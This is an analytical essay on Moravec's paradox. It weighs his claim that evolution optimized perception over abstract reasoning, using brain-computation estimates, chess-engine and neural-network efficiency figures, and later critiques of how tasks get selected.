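# Moravec's paradox as evidence on which human abilities evolution optimized

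## What Moravec observed and what he concluded about evolution

Moravec's paradox is the observation that computers matched people early at formal reasoning, such as arithmetic, logic and board games, and late at perception and movement. It is named after Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University who described the pattern in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. Almost everyone can pick up a cup and hardly anyone can multiply two ten-digit numbers in their head, but machines learned to do the multiplication first. According to Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, machines could multiply such numbers in the 1950s, but software could not mark out every cat in a photograph as well as a person until the 2010s. To pick up a cup, a machine must find it in an image and then also guide a hand to it, close the fingers in a suitable shape and grip firmly enough to lift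 it without spilling.

Moravec argued that the pattern exists because perception and movement are very old abilities that natural selection has had a long time to refine, while abstract thought is so recent that people still do it badly. If he was right, the order in which machines caught up is evidence of which human abilities evolution has brought near their best and which still have much room to improve. It would also suggest that something could reason far better than any human does.

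### Why vision and movement looked easy

The first computers were extremely good at arithmetic. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000), Moravec recalled that in the 1950s they did the work of thousands of clerks, and that people in the artificial intelligence laboratories commonly believed existing machines could perform any human skill with the right program. Early reasoning programs fitted that belief. *Ripples and Puddles*, Moravec's essay for the website Edge, reports that the Logic Theorist, a 1956 program by Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and John Shaw, found proofs about as well as a novice logician, and that Herbert Gelernter's 1963 geometry program equalled a fair human geometer. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider described programs that could rival human intellectual performance in restricted areas.

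Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), later wrote that the field had equated intelligence with "the things that highly educated male scientists found challenging", such as chess and proving theorems. It did not include things a four-year-old does without effort, such as telling a coffee cup from a chair. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes a similar remark by Simon, that everything of interest in cognition takes longer than 100 milliseconds, the time a person needs to recognize their mother. On that view, recognition happens before the interesting part of cognition begins, and the programs of the period mostly reasoned about input that a person had already turned into symbols.

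Papert's memo *The Summer Vision Project* (1966) proposed using the MIT laboratory's summer workers to build a significant part of a visual system. In a popular anecdote about the project, MIT gave the problem of computer vision to a student as a summer job. *50 years of computer vision*, a message to a university mailing list, gives a first-hand account of Marvin Minsky, a founder of the laboratory, telling a class that the group had not been so naive. It also points out that the memo set one specific early goal and did not promise to solve vision in general.

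Not everyone had the order wrong. In a 1960 paper quoted in Langlois (2002), *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, Simon expected computers to duplicate human problem solving within about a decade but judged the field "much further from replacing the eyes, the hands, and the legs". He still thought machines would be technically able to take over every human function in an organization in well under twenty-five years.

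### What happened when computers got cameras and arms

In the early 1970s, groups at MIT and Stanford connected television cameras and robot arms to their computers. Moravec (1991) recalled in *The Universal Robot* that the result was a shock. Programs that only reasoned did their jobs about as well and as fast as college freshmen. The best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table, and often failed completely, performing well below the level of a six-month-old child.

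*Easy Things Are Hard*, a section of Minsky's (1986) book *The Society of Mind*, describes how Minsky, Seymour Papert and their students spent several years on a robot that could build with children's blocks. They wrote programs to find the edges of blocks in the camera image. When those worked poorly, they added others that used touch sensors in the fingertips to check that things were where they appeared to be. The robot also had to recognize its own hand, plan, and verify after every step that the planned action had happened. Even the rule against taking a block out of the tower to build the tower higher turned out to need a lot of hidden machinery. Minsky concluded that many everyday problems are much more complicated than the puzzles and games adults consider hard, and that "we're least aware of what our minds do best". He argued that people notice mental processes that work badly and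 overlook those that work smoothly, which is a claim about awareness and does not mention evolution.

Moravec (1976) had reported much the same pattern ten years earlier in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, writing that the tasks hardest to automate were those people do most naturally, including seeing, hearing and common-sense reasoning. He therefore grouped some reasoning with perception, and Minsky's trouble with the tower was likewise as much a matter of common sense as of eyesight. Moravec drew a sharper contrast in 1988, in a passage of *Mind Children* that Gurevich and Blass (2024) reprint in *On logic and generative AI*. He wrote that researchers could fairly easily get a computer to play checkers or take an intelligence test as well as an adult, but that making it see and move about as well as a one-year-old was "difficult or impossible".

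Other researchers described or applied the same observation. In the 1980s, Brooks applied it by setting out to build robots that sensed and acted with no "cognition" in between. In *The Language Instinct* (1994), the psychologist Steven Pinker drew one main lesson from three and a half decades of work on AI: "the hard problems are easy and the easy problems are hard". More recently, the robotics company Physical Intelligence wrote in *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) that language models can solve mathematical olympiad problems at gold-medal level but cannot write the answer down with a pencil.

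### The evolutionary explanation

Moravec's first explanation, in the 1976 essay, was that computers were a hundred thousand to a million times too slow to match the nervous system at the functions for which humans are "specially wired". He never gave up this argument, but it doesn't explain why people have such wiring for seeing and not for algebra.

An appendix to Moravec's doctoral thesis, *Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation in the Real World by a Seeing Robot Rover* (1980), contains an early version of his evolutionary argument. No plant or stationary animal has imaging eyes or a complex nervous system. Good vision and comparatively high intelligence developed independently in mammals, birds, and the octopus and squid, all of which move about. Moravec inferred that moving through a wide world is demanding, because a mobile animal meets so many different situations that general techniques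 are more useful than narrow ones.

In *Mind Children*, Moravec argued that since the first multicelled animals appeared about a billion years ago, competition for space, food and mates has often favoured the animal that most quickly produced a correct action from inconclusive perceptions. The large sensory and motor regions of the human brain hold the results of that competition. Abstract thought, by contrast, is "a new trick", perhaps less than 100,000 years old, which people have not yet mastered. Moravec thought it was not intrinsically very difficult and only seems so when humans do it. He called deliberate reasoning "the thinnest veneer of human thought", and held that it works only because older, mostly unconscious sensorimotor knowledge supports it.

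Moravec argued in 1991 that people are not very good at reasoning tasks like chess "in an absolute sense", but had not noticed because until recently they had "no competition to show us up". Before computers, a grandmaster could be compared only with other humans, and by that standard was brilliant. People underrate seeing and walking, by contrast, because every healthy person and most animals can do them. Erdil generalizes this idea, arguing that people judge a task's difficulty by how far the best performers stand above ordinary ones. Heavy selection leaves little variation between individuals, so the skills that have been under selection longest look easy.

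### The argument in steps

Moravec's paradox is a fact, or a claimed fact, about machines. Moravec's evolutionary explanation is a claim about animals: that the pattern arises because perception and movement had far longer than reasoning to be refined by selection. A person can accept the observation and reject the explanation, for instance by holding that robots lagged for want of data or research effort. To draw a conclusion about human reasoning from the history of computers takes several further claims, which Moravec ran together in a few paragraphs. Two terms need fixing first. Sensorimotor skill means perceiving the surroundings and controlling the body in them, and abstract reasoning means deliberate, step-by-step thought about symbols, rules or hypothetical cases. The argument then runs:

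1. Machines matched people early at abstract reasoning and late at sensorimotor skill.
2. Machine difficulty (how late, and with how much computing, data and research, machines reached human performance on a task) reflects how well humans do that task.
3. Natural selection has optimized older abilities better than recent ones.
4. Abstract reasoning is a distinct and recent ability.
5. So human reasoning is far from optimized.
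6. So much better reasoning than the human kind is possible.

There are two arguments for the claim in (5) that human reasoning is far from optimized. The first is based on machines. Engineers use human performance as the standard to meet, and if they meet it early and with weak computers, the standard was probably low. The second is based on natural history. If selection improves abilities slowly, an ability 100,000 years old has had one ten-thousandth of the time to improve that a billion-year-old ability has had. Moravec combines the two, using the short history of reasoning to explain the low standard, and the low standard to explain the machines' early success. This is an inference to the best explanation, so how strongly the computer record supports the evolutionary story depends on how well rival explanations account for the same record.

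(3) depends on more than age. Erdil says that a heavily optimized ability is old and that doing it better greatly increases reproductive success. There must also be a better design left to find, since more time would add nothing if selection had quickly reached the best one. Erdil illustrates how slow selection is with antibiotic resistance, which is enormously valuable to a bacterium but can still take hundreds of generations to become predominant in a laboratory population. At 25 years per generation, 100,000 years is about 4,000 human generations.

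The word "distinct" in (4) also matters. If reasoning were mostly reused perceptual machinery, it would inherit that machinery's refinement, and the 100,000-year figure would not apply to it. Moravec partly allows for this when he describes reasoning as a veneer, since he treats only the deliberate layer as recent and the support underneath as old.

Moravec himself went on to make the claim in (6). He reasoned in 1991 that since programs already matched people in some areas of reasoning, programs forty years later, running on computers a million times as fast, "should be quite superhuman".

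### Three meanings of "optimized"

An ability is optimized when natural selection has improved it until the organism's constraints leave little further gain in survival and reproduction. The constraints on a brain are severe, because it uses energy, takes years to grow and serves many purposes with the same tissue. Langlois describes the brain as an evolved product whose design reflects trade-offs under limited resources. An optimized ability can therefore still be mediocre, if improving it would do the animal more harm than good.

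Computational efficiency is the share of the brain's processing capacity that turns into useful output on a given task. By the 1970s, biologists had partly mapped some nerve circuits, such as the flight controller of the locust and the early stages of some visual systems. Moravec thought these circuits were clever and economical, which didn't surprise him because superfluous neurons burden an animal's metabolism. He thought longhand arithmetic was extremely inefficient, because it uses billions of neurons to process about a digit a second.

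"Optimized" can also mean close to the best that any system could do. Headroom on a task is the gap between human performance and the best performance possible with stated resources. In the same 1976 essay in which he praised the economy of nerve circuits, Moravec supposed that physics permits things functionally equivalent to human beings but vastly smaller and more efficient. He reasoned that the time needed to find the best arrangement of parts grows exponentially with the number of parts. Evolution, like engineering, avoids this search by building in stages, from amino acids to proteins to cells to organs. This is far quicker but probably yields a design with more parts than the best one would have.

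A bird's wing may be about as good as selection can make it out of bone, muscle and feathers, yet Moravec observed that aircraft far surpassed biological flight within a few decades of the first successes. Gurevich and Blass add that airplanes fly faster, but birds can land and take off almost anywhere. The room for improvement therefore depends on which aspect of flight is measured.

The claim that older abilities are better optimized is mainly about selection, and doesn't by itself establish how much reasoning could improve. To conclude that much better reasoning is possible, the argument has to assume that long selection brings an ability closer to the best any system could do, as well as closer to what suits the animal.

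### Not yet refined, or never selected for

Human reasoning could also be far from optimized either because selection favoured it but has not had time to perfect it, or because selection never acted on it at all. Moravec's wording supports both readings. His description of abstract thought as a new trick that people have "not yet mastered" suggests that it is still improving. The fictional student in Gurevich and Blass's dialogue takes Moravec to imply that evolution would eventually make slow, deliberate thinking more efficient, and objects that this might take an immense amount of time.

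Moravec called longhand calculation an awkward, unnatural behaviour that people learn laboriously, a "wacky new stunt" performed with neurons of the vision and motor systems. Being good at long division or chess did not help our distant ancestors have more surviving children. Selection is more likely to have favoured the ability to work out how to trap an unfamiliar animal. Langlois, drawing on evolutionary psychology, describes flexible problem solving as the human advantage over competitors that had to wait for their genes to change: zebras cannot quickly become more agile when lions become faster, but people can think of a countermeasure.

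The difference affects what we can infer from a machine's early success at a task. If selection never acted on long multiplication, poor human performance at it shows how well a brain that evolved for other purposes handles an unfamiliar task. It is evidence of how far selection has improved reasoning only if multiplication uses the same capacity that once helped people to hunt and plan. An ability can also be very old without having been strongly selected for. Erdil's example is basic communication, which was under little selection pressure for most of its history because an animal gains little from communicating well when the others around it communicate badly.

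## How much of the brain's computing power arithmetic and chess use

Moravec also made a quantitative version of the argument, which does not depend on when an ability evolved. He estimated the brain's computational efficiency at a task as the computing power a machine needs to match a person at it, divided by the computing power of a whole human brain. If a machine with a millionth of the brain's power does the task equally well, the brain is very inefficient at it, whatever the reason.

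### From the retina to the whole brain

Calculating the share of the brain's computing power that arithmetic and chess use requires an estimate of the total. Moravec (1998), in *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, derived one from the retina, the thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Biologists understood the retina unusually well, and robot vision programs did similar work, so he could compare the two directly.

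About a million nerve fibres leave the retina. Each carries a signal about edges or movement in one patch of the image, and the retina processes about ten images a second. A robot vision program needed about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement. To do the retina's job, a computer would therefore need

1,000,000 detections × 10 per second × 100 instructions = 1 billion instructions per second,

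which is 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec put the whole brain at 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions a second. In 2000 Moravec called this step from retina to brain a "risky extrapolation".

Moravec (1976), in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, had already compared the visual system with a PDP-10, a computer that many AI laboratories used. He supposed that the visual system applies about a thousand simple operations to a million-point image ten times a second, or 10,000 whole-image operations a second. A carefully coded PDP-10 took 160 seconds to do one. By this estimate the visual system was 1.6 million times as fast, but he cut the figure to 100,000 because a general-purpose computer can skip operations that a particular picture doesn't need. In a second estimate, he treated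 the brain as 40 billion switches that can each change state a thousand times a second, and concluded that the whole brain was equivalent to about a million PDP-10s. A PDP-10 carried out about a million instructions a second, so this amounts to 1 million MIPS, a hundredth of the 1998 figure.

The later method assumes that every cubic centimetre of brain has as much computing power as a cubic centimetre of retina. Anders Sandberg objected in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998) that the retina may be a poor sample of the brain, because it is highly optimized and has a very regular structure. Moravec agreed that it is untypical. He thought selection might have packed more computation into the retina than into average nerve tissue, because vision matters so much and the retina has to be thin enough to be transparent. In that case, the estimate of 100 million MIPS is too high. The estimate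 could instead be too low, because brain tissue that doesn't need to be transparent might have room for better designs.

Moravec's evolutionary explanation favours the first possibility. If his explanation is right, the retina calculation overestimates the brain's power and makes reasoning look less efficient than it is.

Sandberg also proposed scaling by the number of neurons. The brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many as the retina. This multiple is smaller than Moravec's, so it gives a lower figure, between 1 million and 10 million MIPS, though Sandberg took it to mean that Moravec's estimate was too small. Moravec preferred to scale by volume because evolution can build two small neurons as easily as one twice the size. Sandberg's other method counted signals between the columns of cells in the cortex, the brain's outer layer. With 10¹⁴ links, 100 signals a second on each and one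 instruction per signal, the brain would need 10 billion MIPS. The estimates from these methods span a factor of 10,000.

### A brain rewired for arithmetic

Arithmetic is the extreme case of a task that uses little of the brain's computing power. People doing arithmetic manage a digit a second. For comparison, Moravec imagined a brain rewired into 10 billion arithmetic circuits, each doing 100 calculations a second. Together they would do a trillion calculations a second, about a million times what early computers could do. A brain has about 100 billion neurons, so each circuit would get about ten, and a "calculation" here must be something small, such as adding two digits.

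Multiplying two ten-digit numbers on paper takes 100 single-digit products and about as many additions. At one step per second, that is more than three minutes' work. If each step counts as one calculation, the rewired brain could do five billion such multiplications per second.

The ratio of a trillion to one shows that the brain has enough neurons to do enormous amounts of arithmetic, but that they aren't connected in the right way for it. Similarly, large language models have often failed at long multiplication, even though they run on chips that do trillions of multiplications a second.

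But the ratio doesn't show that evolution could easily have rewired the brain. Selection works through small inherited changes, and every intermediate stage has to be a working animal. John McCarthy, who directed the Stanford laboratory where Moravec was then a student, made the general point in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE"* (1976) that evolution cannot produce some possible designs.

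The ratio also applies to a brain that Moravec's designer has rewired entirely for arithmetic, so its owner could no longer see the question or write down the answer. But a calculator need not take up the whole brain. A piece the size of a retina, one part in 100,000, would hold 100,000 of the circuits and do ten million calculations a second, and a person could probably spare that much tissue. Lack of room is therefore not a good explanation of why humans never evolved a calculator. More likely, no series of small changes led to one, or selection never favoured fast calculation.

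### Deep Blue and Kasparov

Chess might be a fairer test than arithmetic, since talented people spend their lives getting good at it. In 1997 Deep Blue, a chess machine built by IBM, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in a match. Moravec (1998) wrote in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* that Deep Blue's special-purpose chips processed moves as fast as a general-purpose computer of 3 million MIPS would, about 1/30 of the 100 million MIPS he had estimated for the brain. He thought it "plausible" that Kasparov could apply his brainpower to chess with an efficiency of 1/30, and concluded that the close contest supported the retina calculation. In *Power and Presence*, Moravec (1998) added that hardly anyone else could reach that efficiency.

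It is easy to read this as a measurement of how efficiently Kasparov's brain plays chess. But Moravec assumed the efficiency in order to check the estimate of the brain. The relation between the quantities is

computing needed to match Kasparov = efficiency × computing power of the brain.

Deep Blue's match gives us an estimate of only the product of two unknowns, the brain's total computing power and the efficiency with which it uses that power for chess. If we trust the retina calculation as an estimate of total power, we can work out an efficiency of 1/30. We could instead use the 1/30 figure to work out the brain's total power, but only if we had an independent reason to believe it.

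Moravec's only reason for choosing 1/30 was that it sounded plausible, but many other numbers would too. If he had put the brain at 10 million MIPS, Kasparov's efficiency would have been about a third, and at a billion MIPS it would have been about 1/300. Neither figure is obviously wrong for the best player in the world. With the 1976 estimate of 1 million MIPS, Kasparov's efficiency would have been about 3, as if he had used three times his brain's computing power. Even this would not have refuted the estimate, because Deep Blue might have been wasting most of its power.

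The main weakness of the comparison is that a program might be able to play like Kasparov with less computing than Deep Blue used. Measuring efficiency requires knowing the minimum, and Deep Blue shows only that 3 million MIPS was enough for one program. The match is also inexact evidence that the two players were equally strong. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* points out that winning it does not imply Deep Blue was the stronger player overall.

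The ratio also combines how much of the brain works on chess with how efficiently that part works. A player's brain also handles seeing, breathing and sitting upright, so an efficiency of 1/30 could mean that a thirtieth of the brain plays chess at full efficiency while the rest does other work, or that the whole brain works on chess and wastes nearly all its computing power.

### How little computing strong chess needs

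Chess programs have improved greatly since Deep Blue. In *measuring hardware overhang*, a 2020 post on the AI Alignment Forum, the user hippke estimated how slow a computer could be and still play like Kasparov. The free chess engine Stockfish 8 played thousands of games against slowed-down copies of itself and against older engines, and hippke used old benchmarks to convert its search speed into MIPS. On the Elo scale, the standard measure of chess strength, a grandmaster has about 2,500 points and Kasparov had about 2,850. Stockfish 8 fell to 2,850 at 68 MIPS, which is roughly the speed of a 1994 desktop computer and about 1/44,000 of Deep Blue's figure.

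The test didn't use a real 1994 computer, and the program had a gigabyte of memory, which was almost unheard of in a machine of that time. Benchmarks in the discussion under the post show that a 1990s Pentium searched about half as many positions per MIPS as a recent processor, so the true figure may be nearer 150 MIPS. These corrections are small compared with a factor of 44,000.

If the brain has 100 million MIPS, then Kasparov's efficiency at chess was about 1/1,500,000, not 1/30. The estimate fell only because programmers found better ways to play chess. Any efficiency calculated this way is therefore an upper limit, which will fall again if someone writes a better engine.

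Moravec calculated that detecting edges and movement in one retina takes 1,000 MIPS, about fifteen times the 68 MIPS that Stockfish 8 needs to play at Kasparov's level. Better vision programs might reduce the 1,000, but only so far, because each detection has to compare several points of the image. Even at ten instructions per detection, the retina would need 100 MIPS. This comparison needs no estimate of the whole brain, and it supports Moravec's view of chess better than the Deep Blue argument does.

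Comparing a brain with Stockfish is still somewhat unfair. The engine gets its strength from searching ahead through very large numbers of positions one after another. In the 1998 peer commentary, Moravec noted that the brain is stuck with "shallow masses of very slow components", which limits the methods it can use. A brain might be very well designed given its slow parts and still lose to a fast processor running a method that slow parts cannot run.

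Neural networks that play without searching avoid much of this problem, since they choose a move in a limited number of successive steps. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a network with 270 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. They had Stockfish 16 estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in positions from 10 million human games, which gave 15 billion examples. The network learned to predict these estimates. To play, it rates each legal move and the program picks the highest-rated one, without calculating the opponent's replies.

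This network reached a blitz rating (a few minutes per player) of 2,895 against people on the website Lichess, but only 2,299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues suggested several reasons for the gap. People resign lost positions while programs play on, programs exploit tactical mistakes more severely, and ratings from the two groups of opponents are hard to compare. The network sometimes made aimless moves in a won position instead of finishing the game, so the researchers let Stockfish choose the move in overwhelmingly winning positions.

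They described the result as grandmaster level. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, prefer "master", because online ratings are well above ratings from ordinary tournaments and nobody has tested these networks in long games. *CHSM8* (2026) rates several strong recent networks without search at 2,230 to 2,580 in games against Stockfish. So the networks are evidence about strong human players at fast chess, not about Kasparov in a world championship match.

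Arithmetic and chess need very little computing. In *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, Monroe and Chalmers (2024) designed networks around the geometry of the chessboard and compared them with earlier ones on the same rating scale. An earlier network with 270 million parameters used 427 billion floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) per move and reached a rating of 2,299. Their own network with 240 million parameters reached 2,347 with 12.8 billion operations per move, and one with 6 million parameters reached 2,105 with 214 million operations.

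On Moravec's estimate, the brain could carry out 5 × 10¹⁴ instructions in the five seconds a blitz player might spend on a move. If we count a floating-point operation as one instruction, the 12.8-billion-operation network does the same task with about 1/39,000 of that. It has 15 layers, so slow components working in parallel could in principle do something similar. Slow neurons alone therefore don't explain the low efficiency of human chess.

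A five-million-parameter network can also predict many of the moves people play. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict human moves in Lichess blitz games from the position, the preceding positions and the players' ratings. The smallest of the three main networks predicted the exact move in 55.4 per cent of positions, and one sixteen times larger did so in 57.1 per cent. The moves they missed may depend on deeper thought, or on mood and chance.

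Small chess networks become much stronger when they search. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, trained a network with 6.3 million parameters for two and a half days on a single eight-processor machine, which cost $43 to rent. The network's rating was 1,658 without search and 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move. With the same amount of search, a smaller copy with 470,000 parameters reached 2,873, close to Kasparov's rating. Moravec estimated that the brain has 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons. But each search can require another run of the network, so using a small network with search reduces memory more than computing.

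Braun's ratings are based on Meloni's *Stockfish and Lc0, test at different number of nodes* (2021), which measured how Stockfish's strength changes with the number of positions it examines. On that scale, Stockfish 13 rates 2,700 at 20,000 positions per move and 2,960 at 50,000. An engine therefore needs only a few tens of thousands of positions per move to reach a rating like Kasparov's, although engine and human ratings are only roughly comparable.

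The engines also show that chess can be played far better than humans play it. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives April 2026 ratings of 3,652 for Stockfish and 3,444 for Leela Chess Zero, which combines a neural network with search. If those ratings were on the same scale as Kasparov's, he would score about one point in a hundred games against Stockfish.

All these figures count only the computing done during play, not learning. Monroe and Chalmers trained their larger network on 500 million games, and Braun's network played 3.25 million games against itself. Someone who played twenty games a day for thirty years would play about 220,000. Some of the brain capacity that looks wasted during a game may let a person learn chess from so few examples. The brain must also be ready to do many things besides chess.

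### McCarthy's objection: ideas and not speed

Moravec's estimates imply that machines mainly lacked processing speed. McCarthy doubted this from the start. He wrote that the ideas then current in artificial intelligence might not produce human-level intelligence or vision even with a billion times the processing power, a thousand times more than Moravec thought necessary. He also thought that existing computers, if programmed well enough, could reach human-level intelligence and perhaps human-level vision. But he allowed that the shortest route might include the millionfold increase Moravec wanted.

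McCarthy used Moravec's own figures to make a good argument that computer vision lacked more than speed. By those figures, a PDP-10 could fully process a million-point picture in 160,000 seconds, or less than two days. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time, and a newer model would need only about nine hours. If speed were all that was missing, Moravec could have demonstrated human vision in slow motion, but nobody knew what program to run. Moravec had also claimed that brute-force solutions to most problems in the field were known, which McCarthy called "simply false".

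In the 1998 exchange, Hanson raised a related doubt about whether faster computers would help many researchers, who had chosen problems they believed were limited by how much a program knew. Moravec conceded that other obstacles would appear if a few researchers suddenly received enormous computing power, but he still thought computing power set the pace of progress. He thought McCarthy and others had made "a giant mistake" by trying to copy only the conscious surface of human thought.

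The history of chess partly supports each side. In 1998 Moravec attributed the rise of chess machines to a handful of good ideas and especially to a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences they could explore. But better programming later cut the computing needed to play at Kasparov's level by a factor of tens of thousands. Someone in 1997 who assumed that champion-level chess required Deep Blue's computing power would have greatly overestimated the requirement.

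McCarthy's objection limits which tasks the efficiency argument can cover. Good methods for arithmetic are old and simple, so we know roughly how much computing it takes. For chess, we have only an upper limit on the computing needed, and that limit has already fallen a long way. We have no figure for a task that no machine can do, and slow progress on it may be due as much to missing ideas as to the human brain being very good at it.

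### How far the ratios move with the brain estimate

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, made a much more thorough estimate than Moravec's, using four methods and consulting more than 30 experts. Using the method that models the brain's mechanisms directly, Carlsmith estimated that 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s) would be enough to reproduce learning and the signalling between neurons. In a summary for Open Philanthropy, which commissioned the work, Carlsmith judged it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to perform tasks as well as the brain does. If one instruction counts as one floating-point operation, Moravec's estimate of 10¹⁴ instructions per second is towards the lower end of Carlsmith's range.

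The table shows the brain's efficiency at different points in that range. In the arithmetic column, one digit a second counts as one instruction a second.

| Brain's power (operations per second) | Chess, from Deep Blue | Chess, from Stockfish 8 | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ (Carlsmith, low end) | 1/3 | 1/150,000 | 1/10¹³ |
| 10¹⁴ (Moravec) | 1/30 | 1/1.5 million | 1/10¹⁴ |
| 10¹⁵ (Carlsmith, more likely than not enough) | 1/330 | 1/15 million | 1/10¹⁵ |
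| 10¹⁷ (Carlsmith, high end) | 1/33,000 | 1/1.5 billion | 1/10¹⁷ |

In the Deep Blue column, the estimated efficiency of Kasparov's brain ranges from a third to almost zero. The values in the Stockfish column vary by the same factor of 10,000, but all of them are very small. So the claim that people play chess inefficiently holds across the range of estimates for the brain's computing power, but only because later programs needed so much less computing than Deep Blue.

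Carlsmith asked how much computing would be enough to match what a brain does. For Moravec's rewired brain, the relevant figure is how much computing the same tissue could do if it were wired as well as possible for one task. That figure could be larger, which would make the efficiencies even lower.

A different estimate of the brain's computing power changes the figures for every task by the same factor, so the ratios between tasks stay the same. Under every estimate, champion chess uses that power tens of millions of times more efficiently than ordinary arithmetic, even though both count as abstract reasoning. Slowness at arithmetic is therefore a poor guide to how well people reason about anything else.

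## Other explanations for what machines find easy

The inference from machines to human abilities relies on two disputed claims. The first is that machines matched people early at abstract reasoning and late at sensorimotor skill. The second is that how hard a task is for machines reflects how well people do it. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026), Princeton University computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that nobody has tested the pattern described in the first claim and that the familiar examples of it come from a biased choice of tasks. He also doubts that evolution has anything to do with the pattern.

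### Tasks that interest researchers

Narayanan criticizes the popular version of the paradox, which is broader than Moravec's: whatever is hard for people is easy for AI, and the other way round. To test it, someone would have to take a sample of tasks, measure how hard each one is for people and for machines, and plot the results. The answer would depend on which tasks went into the sample. Narayanan divides them into four groups, with these examples:

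| | Easy for machines | Hard for machines |
|---|---|---|
| Easy for people | Measuring how bright an image is; tic-tac-toe | Playing soccer |
| Hard for people | Searching the web | Picking hit songs; predicting stock prices; reading undeciphered scripts; building a Dyson sphere (a shell that captures a star's energy) |

Researchers care about soccer because people show that the skill is possible and machines don't yet have it, which makes it a good test of progress. Companies invest in web search because it adds so much to what people can do. Programmers solve thousands of problems like measuring brightness, but these get little attention. People rarely mention predicting stock prices either, because it attracts some poor research but almost no progress. Narayanan adds the thousands of NP-complete problems, which no known method solves quickly in every large case. Serious researchers usually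 work on easier, approximate versions.

A worked example shows how much this could matter. Suppose there are 100 tasks in each of the four groups. Machines then find half of the tasks that people find hard easy, and half of them hard, so the correlation is zero. Now suppose researchers discuss 90 tasks from each of the two interesting groups (soccer and web search) and 10 from each of the others. Score a task +1 if it is hard and −1 if it is easy, once for people and once for machines, and multiply the two scores. The product is +1 where people and machines agree and −1 where they differ. Because easy and hard tasks are equally common on both sides, the correlation is the average product:

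(10 + 10 − 90 − 90) / 200 = −0.8.

The choice of tasks has produced all of this very strong negative correlation, and it could even reverse a real relationship. If there are 150 tasks in each group where people and machines agree and 50 in each group where they differ, the true correlation is +0.5. If researchers discuss only a tenth of the tasks on which people and machines agree but nine-tenths of those on which they differ, the correlation among the discussed tasks is −0.5. These numbers are invented, though, and nobody has measured how selective researchers are.

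An older and milder criticism holds that the tasks people find hard and the tasks machines find hard sometimes differ but are not opposites. Single-digit sums are easy for both, and forecasting world politics is hard for both, but such cases are easy to forget because everyone expects them. On this view, Moravec's examples show only that a task people find easy might still be hard for a machine.

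Erdil agrees that the correlation between what is hard for people and what is hard for machines is weak at best, but thinks there is an underlying relation. If brains and artificial neural networks work on similar principles, the same tasks should tend to be hard for both. In Erdil's view, natural selection hides this relation because it works slowly and favors some abilities over others, so it has improved some far more than the rest. This explanation for the missing positive correlation is speculative, since nobody can observe what the correlation would have been without selection.

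Moravec compared abstract reasoning with sensorimotor skill, rather than easy tasks with hard ones. The biased choice of tasks affects his comparison less, but it still matters because some tasks don't fit the pattern. Machines can easily measure brightness, which is a perceptual task, but they have failed to read undeciphered scripts, which is a reasoning task. A computer in 1988 could play checkers but could not cross a cluttered room. Individual facts like these can be established without a sample of tasks, but a sample is needed to generalize from them to abstract reasoning and sensorimotor skill in general.

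### What a fair sample would need

A fair test of the paradox would start from a list of tasks drawn up for another purpose and use a single definition of "hard". Searching the web is hard for people only because reading billions of pages takes too long, but they fail to predict stock prices however much time they have. Whether soccer is hard depends on how well they have to play it.

In *Can We Distinguish Machine Learning from Human Learning?*, Bier, Kantor and colleagues (2019) proposed comparing human and machine learning fairly by counting how many rounds of training each learner needs to master a rule. The order of the examples affects how fast they learn, so researchers would have to average over many orders. People, unlike programs, cannot forget everything and start again, so each order would need new participants, perhaps hundreds in all. Bier and colleagues would then compare only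 how people and machines rank tasks by difficulty, which avoids having to decide how many machine attempts equal one human attempt. They call two tasks an interesting pair if machines find the first harder and people find the second harder.

People's prior knowledge complicates the comparison. In a Bongard problem, a person sees twelve drawings in two groups and has to find the rule that separates the groups. In an example from Bier and colleagues, more than 95 per cent of participants could separate triangles from circles, but only 36 per cent noticed that every shape in one group narrowed in the middle, even though the narrowing is geometrically simple. Bier and colleagues think the triangles were easier because people already had the words and concepts "triangle" and "circle", in which case the scores partly measure earlier learning.

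Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, came closest to a broad sample of tasks, using more than 19,000 work task descriptions from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. Three language models scored each task from 0 to 2 on four features: how much people vary at it, how much training data exists, how much unspoken know-how it takes, and whether the brain has better algorithms for it than neural networks do. Schaal used the variation score as a proxy for how much evolution has optimized an ability, following Erdil's idea that long selection leaves people with similar ability. Management, science and engineering jobs ranked as the most open to automation, and construction, farming and maintenance jobs as the least.

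Schaal considers this consistent with Moravec's evolutionary explanation, but it does not test that explanation, because no machine attempted any of the tasks and the scoring questions already assumed the theory. One of Schaal's calculations does bear on the rival causes, using an earlier index by Eloundou and colleagues that rates how much language models could cut the time tasks take. With eight other measures held fixed, a one-point rise on that index went with a rise of 0.74 in the data score and only 0.18 in the variation score. The rated usefulness of language models therefore followed the supply of data much more closely than the stand-in for evolution.

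Schaal's index also correlates negatively with three indices from before language models were common. Opinions about which jobs are easy to automate changed with the technology, so it is hard to infer a fixed fact about human abilities from them.

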